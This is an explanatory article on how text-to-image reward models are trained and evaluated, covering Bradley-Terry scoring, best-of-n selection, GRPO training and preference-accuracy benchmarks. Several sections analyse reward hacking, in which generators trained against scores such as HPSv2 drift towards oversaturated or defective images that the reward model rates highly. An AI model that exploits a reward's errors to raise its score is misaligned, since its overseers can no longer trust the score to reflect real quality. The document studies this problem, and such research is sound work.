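# Image reward models and human aesthetic judgement: why high scores can go to poor images, and how reward weights are set against human evaluation

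## How image reward models are built and used

An image reward model is a neural network that takes an image, usually with the text prompt that produced it, and returns a score meant to predict how much people would prefer that image. Developers of text-to-image systems use these scores to compare generators, select images and train generators further. A high score does not guarantee a good image. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) pairs clean images with images that contain an artefact, meaning a visible generation defect such as a duplicated limb or two objects fused together. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", HPS, a widely used reward model, gave the clean image 0.2795 and the defective one 0.2988. For a handbag to the left of a toaster, it gave the clean image 0.2272 and the defective one 0.2896.

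A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. Most current generators are diffusion models or closely related to them. They start from random noise and remove a little of it in each of several dozen steps, guided each time by the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can produce many candidates of uneven quality. Pre-training on captioned images teaches a generator broadly what pictures look like, but captions contain little information about which of two competent pictures a person would prefer. Reward models are intended to supply that information.

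### How people's choices become a score

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of two images for the same prompt and a record of which one a person chose. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected the pairs for *Pick-a-Pic* through a public web app. A visitor types a prompt, sees two images, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and repeats this until the visitor changes the prompt. This format kept users more engaged and produced more agreement between raters than the two others the team tried, which were four images at once and two images with no tie option. The dataset version used to train their reward model, PickScore, has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users, who judged images made from their own prompts.

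Hired annotators supplied most of the other datasets. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used prompts written by real users, with four to nine images for each. Annotators rated every image for its match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the whole set. Ranking is an efficient way to get pairs, since ranking nine images yields up to 36 of them, and 8,878 prompts gave 136,892 pairs. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had three annotators judge each pair separately on aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) had 9 to 19 people judge each pair and kept for training only the pairs with more than 95% confidence in the annotators' agreement. This filter produces clean labels but excludes pairs on which people's tastes differ.

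Annotators were also given different instructions. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) points out that Pick-a-Pic told users to click the image they personally preferred, while the HPS datasets combined aesthetic appeal with image quality and match to the prompt. ImageReward's instructions put the least weight on personal taste. "Human preference" therefore means something slightly different for each reward model.

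Training starts from a network that already relates pictures to words. The commonest base among the earlier reward models is CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder produces a vector (a list of numbers), and CLIP's own training on captioned pictures brought the vectors of matching images and captions close together. PickScore is the inner product of the two vectors multiplied by a learned constant T:

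s(x, y) = T · (E_txt(x) · E_img(y))

Here x is the prompt and y the image. For each preference pair, the network scores both images, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between the scores into the probability that a person prefers the first image. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the image the person chose. For a tie, the target probability is one half for each image. Other reward models compute the score with a small extra network on top of the features, but they compare pairs in much the same way. Because training uses only the differences between scores, each model has its own scale.

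### The reward models that recur

The oldest of these models, the LAION aesthetic predictor, was trained on ratings of individual images rather than comparisons between pairs. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-AESTHETICS*, fitted a linear model on CLIP features to ratings from 1 to 10 of how much people liked an image. The model does not take the prompt as input. Schuhmann also tried deeper networks, some of which had slightly lower prediction error, but kept the linear model because its rankings looked best to him.

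MPS, Zhang and colleagues' model, can score the same image under different conditions. Each condition is a list of words, which for aesthetics include light, color and clarity, and the network attends mainly to the parts of the prompt related to those words. HPSv3 outputs a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score, to reduce the effect of doubtful labels on training.

| Reward model | Base network | Training data | Usual scores | Role in 2026 |
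|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor (2022, earlier work) | CLIP ViT-L/14, no prompt | Ratings of synthetic images (176,000), logos (15,000) and photographs (250,000) | 5.4 to 6.2 for current generators | Evaluation |
| ImageReward (2023, earlier work) | BLIP | 136,892 pairs | −1.2 to 0.3 for generators of its time, 1.0 to 1.3 for current ones | Evaluation |
| PickScore (2023, earlier work) | CLIP-H | 583,747 choices | 20 to 22 | Evaluation and training |
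| HPSv2 (2023, earlier work) | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 798,090 choices | 23.6 to 27.9 | Evaluation and guided generation |
| HPSv2.1 (2024, earlier work) | As HPSv2 | Revised data of higher quality | 14.5 to 31.3 | Evaluation |
| MPS (2024, earlier work) | CLIP-H with cross-attention | 918,315 pairs, four judgements each | 7.55 and 9.23 for two sample faces | Audits of bias |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million comparisons | −0.2 to 10.6 | Evaluation and training |

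Most of these scores are averages over many images from one generator. The figures for current generators come from *VaLoP* (2026), which covers Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and from *ExploreNet* (2026), where the generators had already been trained on a reward. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (November 2026) still used earlier models (PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and the LAION predictor) as evaluation metrics.

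Scores are easy to misread because papers report them on different scales. Many papers divide HPS scores by 100, so that 28 becomes 0.28, and PickScore values are around 0.85 in *ExploreNet* but around 22 in *VaLoP*. The HPS project's software page, *HPS v2* (2023), warns that scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1 cannot be compared with each other, and that comparisons are meaningful only between images for the same prompt. In the handbag and toaster example, the defective image led by 6.2 points on the 100-point scale. That is more than the difference between the page's average scores for the SDXL base model and the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 under either version, although scores for single images vary much more than averages.

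Earlier reward models are often criticised for the images they were trained on. Ma and colleagues report that the newest generator in HPSv2's training data was Stable Diffusion 2.0. Their own dataset added real photographs and images from newer generators, and they replaced CLIP with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. *HPSv3++* (2026) uses a newer base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and adds 212,000 pairs of images. Both images in each new pair come from Qwen-Image, and annotators judged either faithfulness to the prompt or aesthetic quality, never a blend. These pairs are closer to the comparisons needed when a reward model is used to train a generator, because it must then distinguish between several images from that one generator.

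Other projects use more preference data, or none. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses PickScore alongside a preference model trained on about 5 million votes from the Arena leaderboard, covering more than 100 generators. *Mage-Flow* (2026) uses a general vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to grade images against a bank of written quality criteria. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) takes an approach between these two. A fine-tuned vision-language model answers 61 yes-or-no questions about an image, and the score is a weighted sum of the answers.

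### Scores for matching the prompt

A separate family of rewards measures whether the image shows what the prompt asked for, regardless of how good it looks. The simplest is the CLIP score, which is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt and requires no training on human choices. Object detectors provide a more literal check. *AdaPilot* (2026) uses a detector called Grounding DINO to find the objects named in the prompt, and bases half the score on their presence, a quarter on their positions and a quarter on their number. Question-answering scores such as VQAScore turn the prompt into a question about the image and measure the probability that a vision-language model gives a favourable answer. For prompts that ask for lettering, developers run text-recognition software on the image and count the wrong characters.

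Except for LAION's predictor, preference models also receive the prompt, and annotators usually saw it too. Preference models therefore overlap with prompt-matching models, but less than one might expect. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often picks more attractive images than plain CLIP does, though these sometimes follow the prompt less faithfully. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that widely used reward models do poorly on targeted tests of counting, relations and similar skills. Fine-tuning on preferences eroded these skills even in strong vision-language models, so a weak base network is not the only cause. This is one reason developers combine a preference reward with a prompt-matching one.

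### Four uses of a score

**Ranking generators.** To rank generators with a reward model, researchers run each one on a fixed list of prompts and average the scores. Ma and colleagues did this for 11 generators and 12,000 prompts. Generators can also be ranked by human votes. The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of side-by-side comparisons in which people prefer one system's image. Public leaderboards such as LMArena show visitors images from two generators, record the vote and compute an Elo rating for each generator. Each vote raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, and the change is larger when the lower-rated generator wins. After many votes, the gap between two ratings predicts how often one generator beats the other. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) gives a rating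 of 1193 after reward training, 78 points higher than before, which would mean beating the earlier version in about 61% of votes.

**Filtering data.** Developers can use scores to choose a generator's training images. Schuhmann ran the aesthetic predictor on the roughly 2.4 billion English-captioned images in LAION-5B, a collection gathered from the web. About 600 million scored 5 or higher, and only 12 million scored 6 or higher. The first Stable Diffusion was trained on the subset scoring 5 or higher. Filtering can also let one model's scores influence another's. To represent the upper end of quality for HPSv3, Ma and colleagues used real photographs that an aesthetic predictor scored in the top 10% of each category.

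**Choosing the best of several images.** In best-of-n selection, the generator makes n images for one prompt from different starting noise, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues illustrated it with n = 64, and *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses n = 10. The generator does not change, so the method can only find images it could already produce, and the computation required grows with n. Within these limits, the method does work. When Kirstain and colleagues varied both the noise and the wording of the prompt and used PickScore to select an image, human raters preferred the result to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time.

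One way to train a generator with a reward model is to send gradients through the reward. The reward model is a differentiable network, so one can compute how each of the generator's parameters should change to raise the score. Xu and colleagues do this in ReFL. Out of 40 denoising steps, they stop at a random one between the 30th and the 40th, predict the finished image from there, score it and pass the gradient back into the generator. They chose this range because ImageReward's scores are uniformly low for the first 15 steps and reliably separate good images from bad ones only after about 30. Using the last step alone made training unstable.

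The other way is reinforcement learning, at present mostly in the form of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt the generator makes a group of images, and the reward model scores them all. Each image then gets an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

where r_i is its score. Training makes the denoising steps behind images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. GRPO needs only the scores, no gradient, so the reward can be an object detector, a text reader or even a set of verdicts. In *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), where GRPO trains a language model that picks a generator's settings, the main reward is an image's win rate within its group. Gemini 3 Flash compares every pair in both orders, and a contradictory answer counts as a tie.

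Both kinds of training, as well as selection, risk reward hacking, in which the score rises while the images get worse by the standard the score was meant to represent. The bird and the scissors are scoring errors, which become reward hacking when a process that searches for high scores finds and multiplies them. Repeated selection can be enough to cause this. Ma and colleagues built a procedure that picks the best image, adds noise to it, regenerates it and picks again. When the procedure used PickScore to choose images, the colours became excessively saturated and the content drifted from the prompt. Gradient methods may be more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning because they follow the reward's gradient directly, a hypothesis that Hong and colleagues attribute to earlier work on reinforcement learning for diffusion models.

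### Two meanings of calibration

When developers use several rewards at once, they usually multiply each score by a reward weight and add the results. A plain sum makes little sense when one score is typically around 22 and another around 0.3, so *DreOPD* (2026) rescales every metric by its minimum and maximum before averaging. Weight calibration means setting the weights so that the combined score, or the generator trained on it, agrees with human evaluation. A reward model's probabilities are calibrated in the statistical sense if they match how often people choose each image. For example, among all the pairs where the model gives the first image a 70% chance, people should choose the first image 70% of the time. A model can meet this standard perfectly and still be given a bad weight in the combined score.

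## Why a reward score does not measure how much people like an image

Even a reward model with perfectly calibrated probabilities does not measure how much people like an image, because training on preference pairs produces scores with no zero point and no fixed unit. Other problems come from the similarity measure inside the network, and from developers selecting or training on the highest scores.

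### Only differences between scores carry meaning

In its general form, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person chooses image A over image B as

P(A over B) = σ((r_A − r_B) / t), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, t is a constant called the temperature, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. A scaled gap of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 4 gives 98%.

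If an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt x is added to the score of every image for that prompt, the difference between two images' scores becomes (r_A + c(x)) − (r_B + c(x)), which is still r_A − r_B. The predicted probabilities therefore stay the same, and the model fits the data equally well. For example, if two pictures of a lighthouse score 21.0 and 20.5 and two pictures of a teapot score 19.0 and 18.5, a model that gave the teapots 23.0 and 22.5 would match the recorded choices equally well. Nobody was asked to choose between a lighthouse and a teapot, so whether the lighthouses outscore the teapots depends on the starting network and the course of training.

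This explains the HPS project's warning against comparing scores across prompts. Two generators can still be compared by their average scores over the same list of prompts, because c(x) adds the same amount to both averages and cancels in the difference. When a single cut-off is applied to images for many different prompts, c(x) does not cancel, so whether an image passes depends partly on its prompt.

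Some developers describe their training loss differently, but it has the same limitation. Kirstain and colleagues minimise the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the recorded choice and the predicted probabilities. Ma and colleagues show algebraically that this loss and the Bradley-Terry loss reduce to the same function of the score difference. For language models, which use the same formula, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises adding a separate calibration step wherever an application needs a single score to work as a probability. The LAION predictor, which learned from ratings, is an exception.

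The temperature t sets the unit of the scores. Doubling both t and every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the size of a gap between two scores has no meaning unless t is known. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), which fits the Bradley-Terry model to human judgements of text, sets t to 100 and notes that the number is arbitrary.

The learned constant T in PickScore's formula already serves as 1/t, and the example code on the model's Hugging Face page applies it before computing probabilities. A PickScore gap of 0.5 therefore converts to a probability of σ(0.5), or 62%, that a person picks the higher-scoring image.

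HPSv2's published scores are similarities of around 0.27, without the multiplier used in training, so a gap of 0.04 has to be scaled up before it can be converted to a probability. The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), caps this multiplier at 100. *MuMIC* (2022) gives its logarithm in the pretrained network as 4.605, which makes the multiplier almost exactly 100. If HPSv2 kept that value through fine-tuning, a gap of 0.04 becomes 4, and the predicted probability that the higher-scoring image is preferred is 98%. With a multiplier of 50, it would be 88%. Although HPSv2's gap looks twelve times smaller than PickScore's, it therefore represents a far more confident prediction.

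A reward model can err badly. HPS scored Hong and colleagues' defective picture of a handbag and a toaster 0.0624 higher than the clean one. With a multiplier of 100, the same conversion turns that gap into a predicted 99.8% chance that people would choose the defective picture.

Even a correct prediction of 98% is a statement about two images, and both may be poor. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, warn that a Bradley-Terry reward often fails to measure how good a sample is, even when the model predicts choices accurately. They replace each score with an estimated win rate against other images that the untrained generator makes for the same prompt:

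R_ca(i) = average over the other images j of σ(r_i − r_j).

For three images with PickScores of 21.0, 20.5 and 20.0, the new values are 0.68, 0.50 and 0.32. Adding a constant to all three scores does not change these values, and every prompt now has the same range from 0 to 1. The conversion removes the arbitrary zero point, but it still compares images with the generator's own output. If the generator draws hands badly, an image with mildly deformed hands can get a high value.

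### Votes count heads, not strength of feeling

Suppose 60 people out of 100 would rate image A one point higher than image B, and the other 40 would rate it five points lower. A's average rating is then 1.4 points below B's (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4). But A wins the vote 60 to 40, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The lead would be the same if the 60 strongly preferred A and the 40 only slightly preferred B.

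The average rating is arguably no better as a standard, because it assumes that one person's five points equal another's. Counting votes avoids that assumption, but a developer who reads the reward score as a measure of how much people like an image makes it anyway, without any data on whether it holds.

The model also misrepresents the disagreement because it gives each image one score for everybody. It treats a 60–40 split between two camps with opposite tastes as noise in people's judgements of two nearly equal images. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces this to the model's origin in chess ratings, where each player's performance varies around a central score. Reward learning usually keeps the score and discards the variation, and the paper suggests that a learned variance term could restore some of it. Such a term could mark image A as disputed, but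 it would not show which camp felt more strongly.

How votes are collected can reverse the result, even if people's preferences stay the same. In Pick-a-Pic, voters can declare a tie, which counts as half a vote for each image. If all 60 voters with a mild preference did so, A would get 30 votes and B would get 70, giving B a fitted lead of 0.85.

Comparisons with more images can also recover some of the information that a single pair loses. If images C and D are added, and the 60 rank the four as A, B, C, D while the 40 rank them B, C, D, A, then over all six pairs B wins 240 of the 600 votes, A wins 180, C wins 140 and D wins 40. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model ranks images by total wins, so B now ranks above A, although a majority still prefers A to B. ImageReward's annotators ranked whole sets of images, so its data contain this kind of information.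 However, a ranking records only position, so it doesn't distinguish an annotator who likes A slightly less than the other images from one who strongly dislikes it.

Collecting more votes per pair helps with a different problem, which is measuring how much annotators agree. HPSv3 had enough annotators per pair to distinguish a 60–40 split from a unanimous choice, though its agreement filter would probably have excluded the pair in this example.

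### Detail that the prompt does not mention

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that building a reward model on CLIP's similarity score works against detailed images. They split the information in an image v into the part it shares with the prompt t and the part it adds:

I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v|t).

The added part includes texture, atmosphere and anything else the prompt leaves open. They then approximate the CLIP score as

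CLIP(v,t) ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) · I(v)).

A short prompt might contain 10 units of information. A poor image that conveys 5 of them and contains 30 units in all scores 5/√(10 × 30), or 0.29. A better image that conveys all 10 and contains 40 units scores 10/√(10 × 40), or 0.50. A third image also conveys all 10, but its detailed background brings its total to 90 units, so its score falls to 10/√(10 × 90), or 0.33. On this account, a reward based on similarity is useful while generators still miss parts of the prompt, but starts to penalise improvement once they convey all of it.

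The formula is a heuristic. Mutual information is a property of probability distributions over many images and texts, while cosine similarity measures the angle between two particular vectors that a network has learned. Ba and colleagues give no derivation connecting the two. There is also some tension in their argument, because they say CLIP's training leads its encoders to keep only the information needed to match pictures with text. An encoder that discarded all the extra detail would give the second and third images the same score.

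Suppose an image's vector has a component of length 1 along the prompt's vector and a component of length b at right angles to it, where b represents content that the prompt does not mention. The cosine similarity is then 1/√(1 + b²), which is 0.32 when b is 3 and 0.24 when b is 4. So extra detail lowers the score if it increases b without increasing the component that matches the prompt. Whether a given encoder behaves this way has to be measured.

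Ba and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo to compare images made from short prompts with images made from versions of the same prompts that language models had enriched. The enriched images had a lower average CLIP score (0.326 against 0.340) and a lower ImageReward score (0.914 against 0.955). The LAION predictor, which scores images without the prompt, rated them higher, at 6.78 against 6.56. PickScore was almost the same, at 22.012 against 22.034. By the conversion above, that gap amounts to a 50.5% preference for the plainer image. In a separate test on pairs, PickScore gave the detailed image the higher score about 75% of the time. The argument therefore fits plain CLIP much better than it fits PickScore, a CLIP model trained on half a million human choices.

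The proposed remedy is a score called ICT, for "image-contained-text", whose training labels stop rising once the similarity reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.30, for example, similarities of 0.326 and 0.340 would both get the full mark of 1. A second model, HP, then rates the image without the prompt. Images from enriched prompts always get the full mark automatically, without a vote, so the method builds in the assumption that more detail is better.

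### Selecting the highest score also selects error

Suppose now that a score is correct on average and differs from true quality only by random error:

score = quality + error.

Suppose quality and error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator makes 64 images for one prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of quality and error add up. The highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 2.34 × 1.41, or 3.31. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation, so each accounts for half of that score on average. The winner's expected true quality is therefore 1.66, and the score overstates it by a factor of two. A perfect judge would have picked an image with an average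 quality of 2.34.

Choosing the highest-scoring of 64 images still raises expected quality from 0 to 1.66, which is better than about 95% of the generator's images. Expected quality also keeps rising with more candidates, and is only 1.01 when choosing from 8. If errors are normal and constant in size, a higher score is always evidence of higher quality, even when it overstates that quality. Larger errors reduce the gain but don't eliminate it. When the error's standard deviation is three times that of quality, the highest-scoring of 64 images still has an expected quality of 0.74.

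If a few errors are very large, however, choosing from a larger batch can make the result worse. Suppose that only 1 image in 100 has a defect that the reward model scores as a merit. Its true quality is −2, but its score is 6, higher than that of nearly any ordinary image. In a batch of 8, the chance of at least one such image is about 8%, and the expected quality of the highest-scoring image is 0.77. In a batch of 64, the chance is 47%, and the expected quality falls to −0.08, slightly below that of an image picked at random. In a batch of 256, the expected quality is close to −1.7.

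Two properties of the error produce this result. The first is a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. If these errors are unrelated to quality, the highest-scoring image in a very large batch wins almost entirely because of error, and its expected quality falls back towards the average. If the defective images in the example had average quality (0 instead of −2), the expected quality would be 0.87 for the best of 64 and 0.15 for the best of 256. The second property, needed for expected quality to fall below average, is that large errors favour bad images. This can happen with images unlike the training data, because the model has not learned from human choices that such images are bad. The risk is especially high when a generator is being trained, because its images can become unlike those the reward model learned from.

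Human choices suggest that selecting images by score can make the results either better or worse. In Kirstain and colleagues' selection test, raters preferred PickScore's choices to the LAION predictor's 85.1% of the time. They also preferred PickScore's choices to the generator's ordinary output, but by a smaller margin. If these preferences are roughly consistent with one another, the LAION predictor's choices were worse than images taken without selection. The candidates included images from prompts with added phrases such as "award-winning". Because the LAION predictor ignores the prompt, it may have chosen some of these images even when they matched the user's request less well.

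### GRPO enlarges small gaps

GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so a tiny lead can count as much as a large one. If four images score 0.300, 0.301, 0.301 and 0.302, the average is 0.301 and the standard deviation is 0.00071, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Four images that score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 get the same advantages, although the gaps between their scores are a hundred times wider.

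If these are HPSv2 scores with a multiplier of 100, the best image in the first group has a 55% chance of being preferred to the worst. In the second group the chance is nearly 100%, but GRPO reinforces the best image equally in both groups.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. They show that the size of the training update is divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so small differences have a larger effect when the scores are close together. Images from one generator for the same prompt often look alike, and reward models such as HPSv2 give them tightly clustered scores.

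Amplification makes images worse in a particular direction when the small score gaps consistently favour the same trait. If the gaps were random, they would favour saturated colours in one group and muted colours in the next. Over many groups the updates would largely cancel out, and learning would be slow and unstable. But if stronger saturation adds 0.001 to the score every time, every group of near-equals produces a full-strength update towards saturation, and these updates accumulate. Wang and colleagues' training runs drifted consistently in this way, towards oversaturated images with HPSv2 and unnaturally dark ones with a reward model called UnifiedReward.

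Wang and colleagues replace scores with comparisons. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is its win rate. With four images in a clear order, the win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. They argue that it is easier to say which of two similar images is better than to score each one accurately, and that win rates spread out more than scores do.

However, the method still divides by the standard deviation, now that of the win rates. The four images in the example get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether the best image is far better than the rest or barely distinguishable from them, so the updates do not shrink when the images are nearly equal. The method can make the ranking more reliable. But if the judge has a small, consistent bias towards dark images, a group that differs only in darkness will still produce a full set of wins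 and losses.

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with 8 images each, then tested it on 600 other prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether the images met the prompts' requirements. They report that the generator's score rose from 61.3% before training to 69.5% with pairwise rewards and 63.6% with UnifiedReward scores, but fell to 58.8% with HPSv2. Part of the advantage of pairwise rewards may come from a better judge, because the pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, is a different model from UnifiedReward. PickScore and ImageReward also rated the images from pairwise training highest, but both had rated the oversaturated HPSv2 images above the original ones as well, so their ratings are not good evidence of whether the hacking has stopped.

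### Prompts have different ceilings

The highest score a good image can reach also depends on the prompt. One reason is that the Bradley-Terry formula lets all the scores for a prompt x shift by the same arbitrary amount, c(x). Another is that some subjects offer more of what a reward model favours. If a model favours ornament, for example, an image of a baroque ballroom can score higher than one of a plain white wall.

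Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts, scored them with ICT and found clearly different ranges. They argue that common gradient methods ignore these differences. Such methods minimise a loss of the form

L = C − (weighted sum of the rewards),

where C is one target for all prompts. For prompts whose ceiling lies below C, they argue, the generator can get closer to the target only by exploiting the reward model's errors.

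Good pictures of the wall might reach at most 0.70, and good pictures of the ballroom 0.95. The constant C in the loss does not affect the gradient, and the push towards a higher score is equally strong at every score and for every prompt. This does harm because the push has no stopping point. The wall reaches 0.70 early, and training continues because the ballroom is still improving. A target that does affect the gradient can make the imbalance worse. With a squared loss (0.95 − score)², the push is proportional to the remaining distance to 0.95. It falls to zero as the ballroom reaches its ceiling, but at the wall's ceiling a gap of 0.25 remains, so training keeps pushing towards a score that no good image of the wall can reach.

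GRPO sets no global target, and it removes c(x) by subtracting the group's average, but it can still lead to a similar result. As the images for a prompt approach the highest scores they can reach, their scores bunch together and the standard deviation shrinks. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, which turns the small differences that remain into full-sized advantages.

Ba and colleagues' method gives each prompt its own targets. Before training, the generator makes 50 images per prompt, and several reward models score each one. An image becomes a target if no other image in the batch scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. These images form the Pareto frontier. Optimal transport, a technique for finding the best overall match between two sets of points, then assigns the generator's new images to these targets, and training moves the new images' scores towards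 those of their targets. The targets are imperfect estimates of each prompt's ceiling, because 50 images may not include the best the prompt allows, and selection inflates the highest of the 50 scores, as in the best-of-64 calculation.

Two of the baselines in the experiments use prompt-specific ceilings without optimal transport, which makes them a useful check on the theory. Ba and colleagues counted how many images scored higher than the original generator's on all four reward models (ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS).

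| Training target | Better on all four rewards | Worse on all four rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One global target, four choices of weights | 12.4% to 13.4% | 2.6% to 3.7% |
| A ceiling for each prompt, rewards combined | 13.7% | 3.5% |
| A ceiling for each prompt and each reward | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| Full method | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Replacing the global target with prompt-specific ceilings made little difference when the rewards were combined, and made results worse when each reward had its own ceiling. Most of the improvement came with the full method, which also uses GPT-4o to detect and remove reward models that the generator has begun to exploit. Human judges preferred the full method's images to those of a global-target baseline 80% of the time, but to those of the two ceiling baselines only 73% and 69%, which suggests that the ceilings helped somewhat. There is good evidence that ceilings differ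 between prompts, but it is much less certain how much reward hacking this causes, because no experiment in the paper changes only the ceilings and asks people to compare the results directly.

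## How often reward models choose the image people choose

Preference accuracy is the share of image pairs in which a reward model gives the higher score to the image a person chose. Researchers measure it on ordinary pairs that the model did not see in training. Guessing gives 50%. Even a perfect model would fall short of 100%, because people often disagree about the same pair.

### How often people agree with each other

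If 70 out of 100 people prefer image A to image B, two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always picks A agrees with a random person 70% of the time. So a model can beat the agreement rate between two people by predicting the majority choice. In general, if two people agree on a share a of the pairs, the best possible accuracy against one person's choices lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. The upper value applies when people split in the same proportion on every pair, and the lower one when they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

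Xu and colleagues found that two annotators of ImageReward's data agreed 65.3% of the time, which puts the ceiling on accuracy between 65% and 78%. The researchers agreed with each other 71.2% of the time. ImageReward's accuracy averaged 65.1% over 466 test prompts, with 6,399 comparisons in all. The test labels came from annotators who agreed relatively well with the researchers, so the ceiling for this test may be a little higher. The agreement figures have wide margins of error. A single annotator matched the majority only 53.9% of the time, which is odd because two annotators matched each other more often.

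Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, had ten annotators rank the images within each of 400 groups. Each group has one image from each of nine generators, and a quarter of the groups also include a real photograph. This gives 15,300 pairs of images and 153,000 judgements. On this test set (HPDv2), two annotators agreed 78.1% of the time, and one annotator agreed with the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. The paper's reward model, HPSv2, scored 83.3%.

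Agreement was higher on HPDv2 largely because many of its pairs are easy. Annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, the lowest-scoring generator in the project's benchmark. Agreement fell to 65.2% when they compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0, and the lowest figure for any two generators was 61.6%. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know how different the paired images were.

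Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5% among annotators for HPDv3, the HPSv3 dataset, against 59.9% for HPDv2. Convergence must be a different measure from agreement between two annotators, which Wu and colleagues put at 78.1% for HPDv2, but the difference in convergence suggests that HPDv3's labels are more consistent. People also seem to agree more on narrow questions than on overall preference. Xu and colleagues report 89.3% consistency between annotators on the yes-or-no questions behind VisionReward, although annotators will often agree by chance on any question that nearly always has the same answer.

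The human accuracy figure in Pick-a-Pic measures how well other people guess a user's choice. Kirstain and colleagues took 500 test pairs, each from a different user's prompt, and asked friends and colleagues to judge them. These judges scored 68.0% and PickScore scored 70.5%. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman performance, but point out that the judges did not know what the user had in mind. With 500 pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about two points, so the 2.5-point gap is weak evidence that PickScore is better.

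This test counts ties, so the random baseline is 56.8% instead of 50%. A prediction earns one point if it matches the user's answer, half a point if only one of the two is a tie, and otherwise nothing. Each model predicts a tie when its probabilities for the two images differ by less than a threshold, which the researchers chose on separate validation pairs. A model that called every pair a tie would also score 56.8% if 68 of the 500 pairs were ties. The LAION predictor scored 56.8%, no better than the random baseline.

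### Results on five test sets

Ma and colleagues compared eight models on the first four test sets in this table. The MonetBench column comes from the VisionReward paper and leaves out ties.

| Model | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward | MonetBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 65.1% | 48.6% | 60.8% | 57.1% | – |
| LAION predictor | 76.8% | 59.9% | 56.8% | 57.4% | – |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% | 56.5% |
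| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 61.6% | 57.6% |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 65.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% | 55.6% |
| MPS | 83.5% | 64.3% | 63.1% | 67.5% | 50.7% |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% | 72.8% | 66.8% | – |
| VisionReward | 81.7% | – | – | – | 59.5% |

The Pick-a-Pic column may mix two scoring rules. The older models' figures exactly match Kirstain and colleagues' tie-adjusted results, so the newer models' figures are comparable with them only if Ma and colleagues used the same rule.

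Reward models look most accurate on HPDv2. The LAION predictor, which does not use the prompt, reaches 76.8% on it, higher than ImageReward and almost as high as the agreement between two people. Judging which image looks more polished is apparently enough for most of its pairs. HPSv2 also had an advantage, because Wu and colleagues chose the training settings that maximised its accuracy on this test set.

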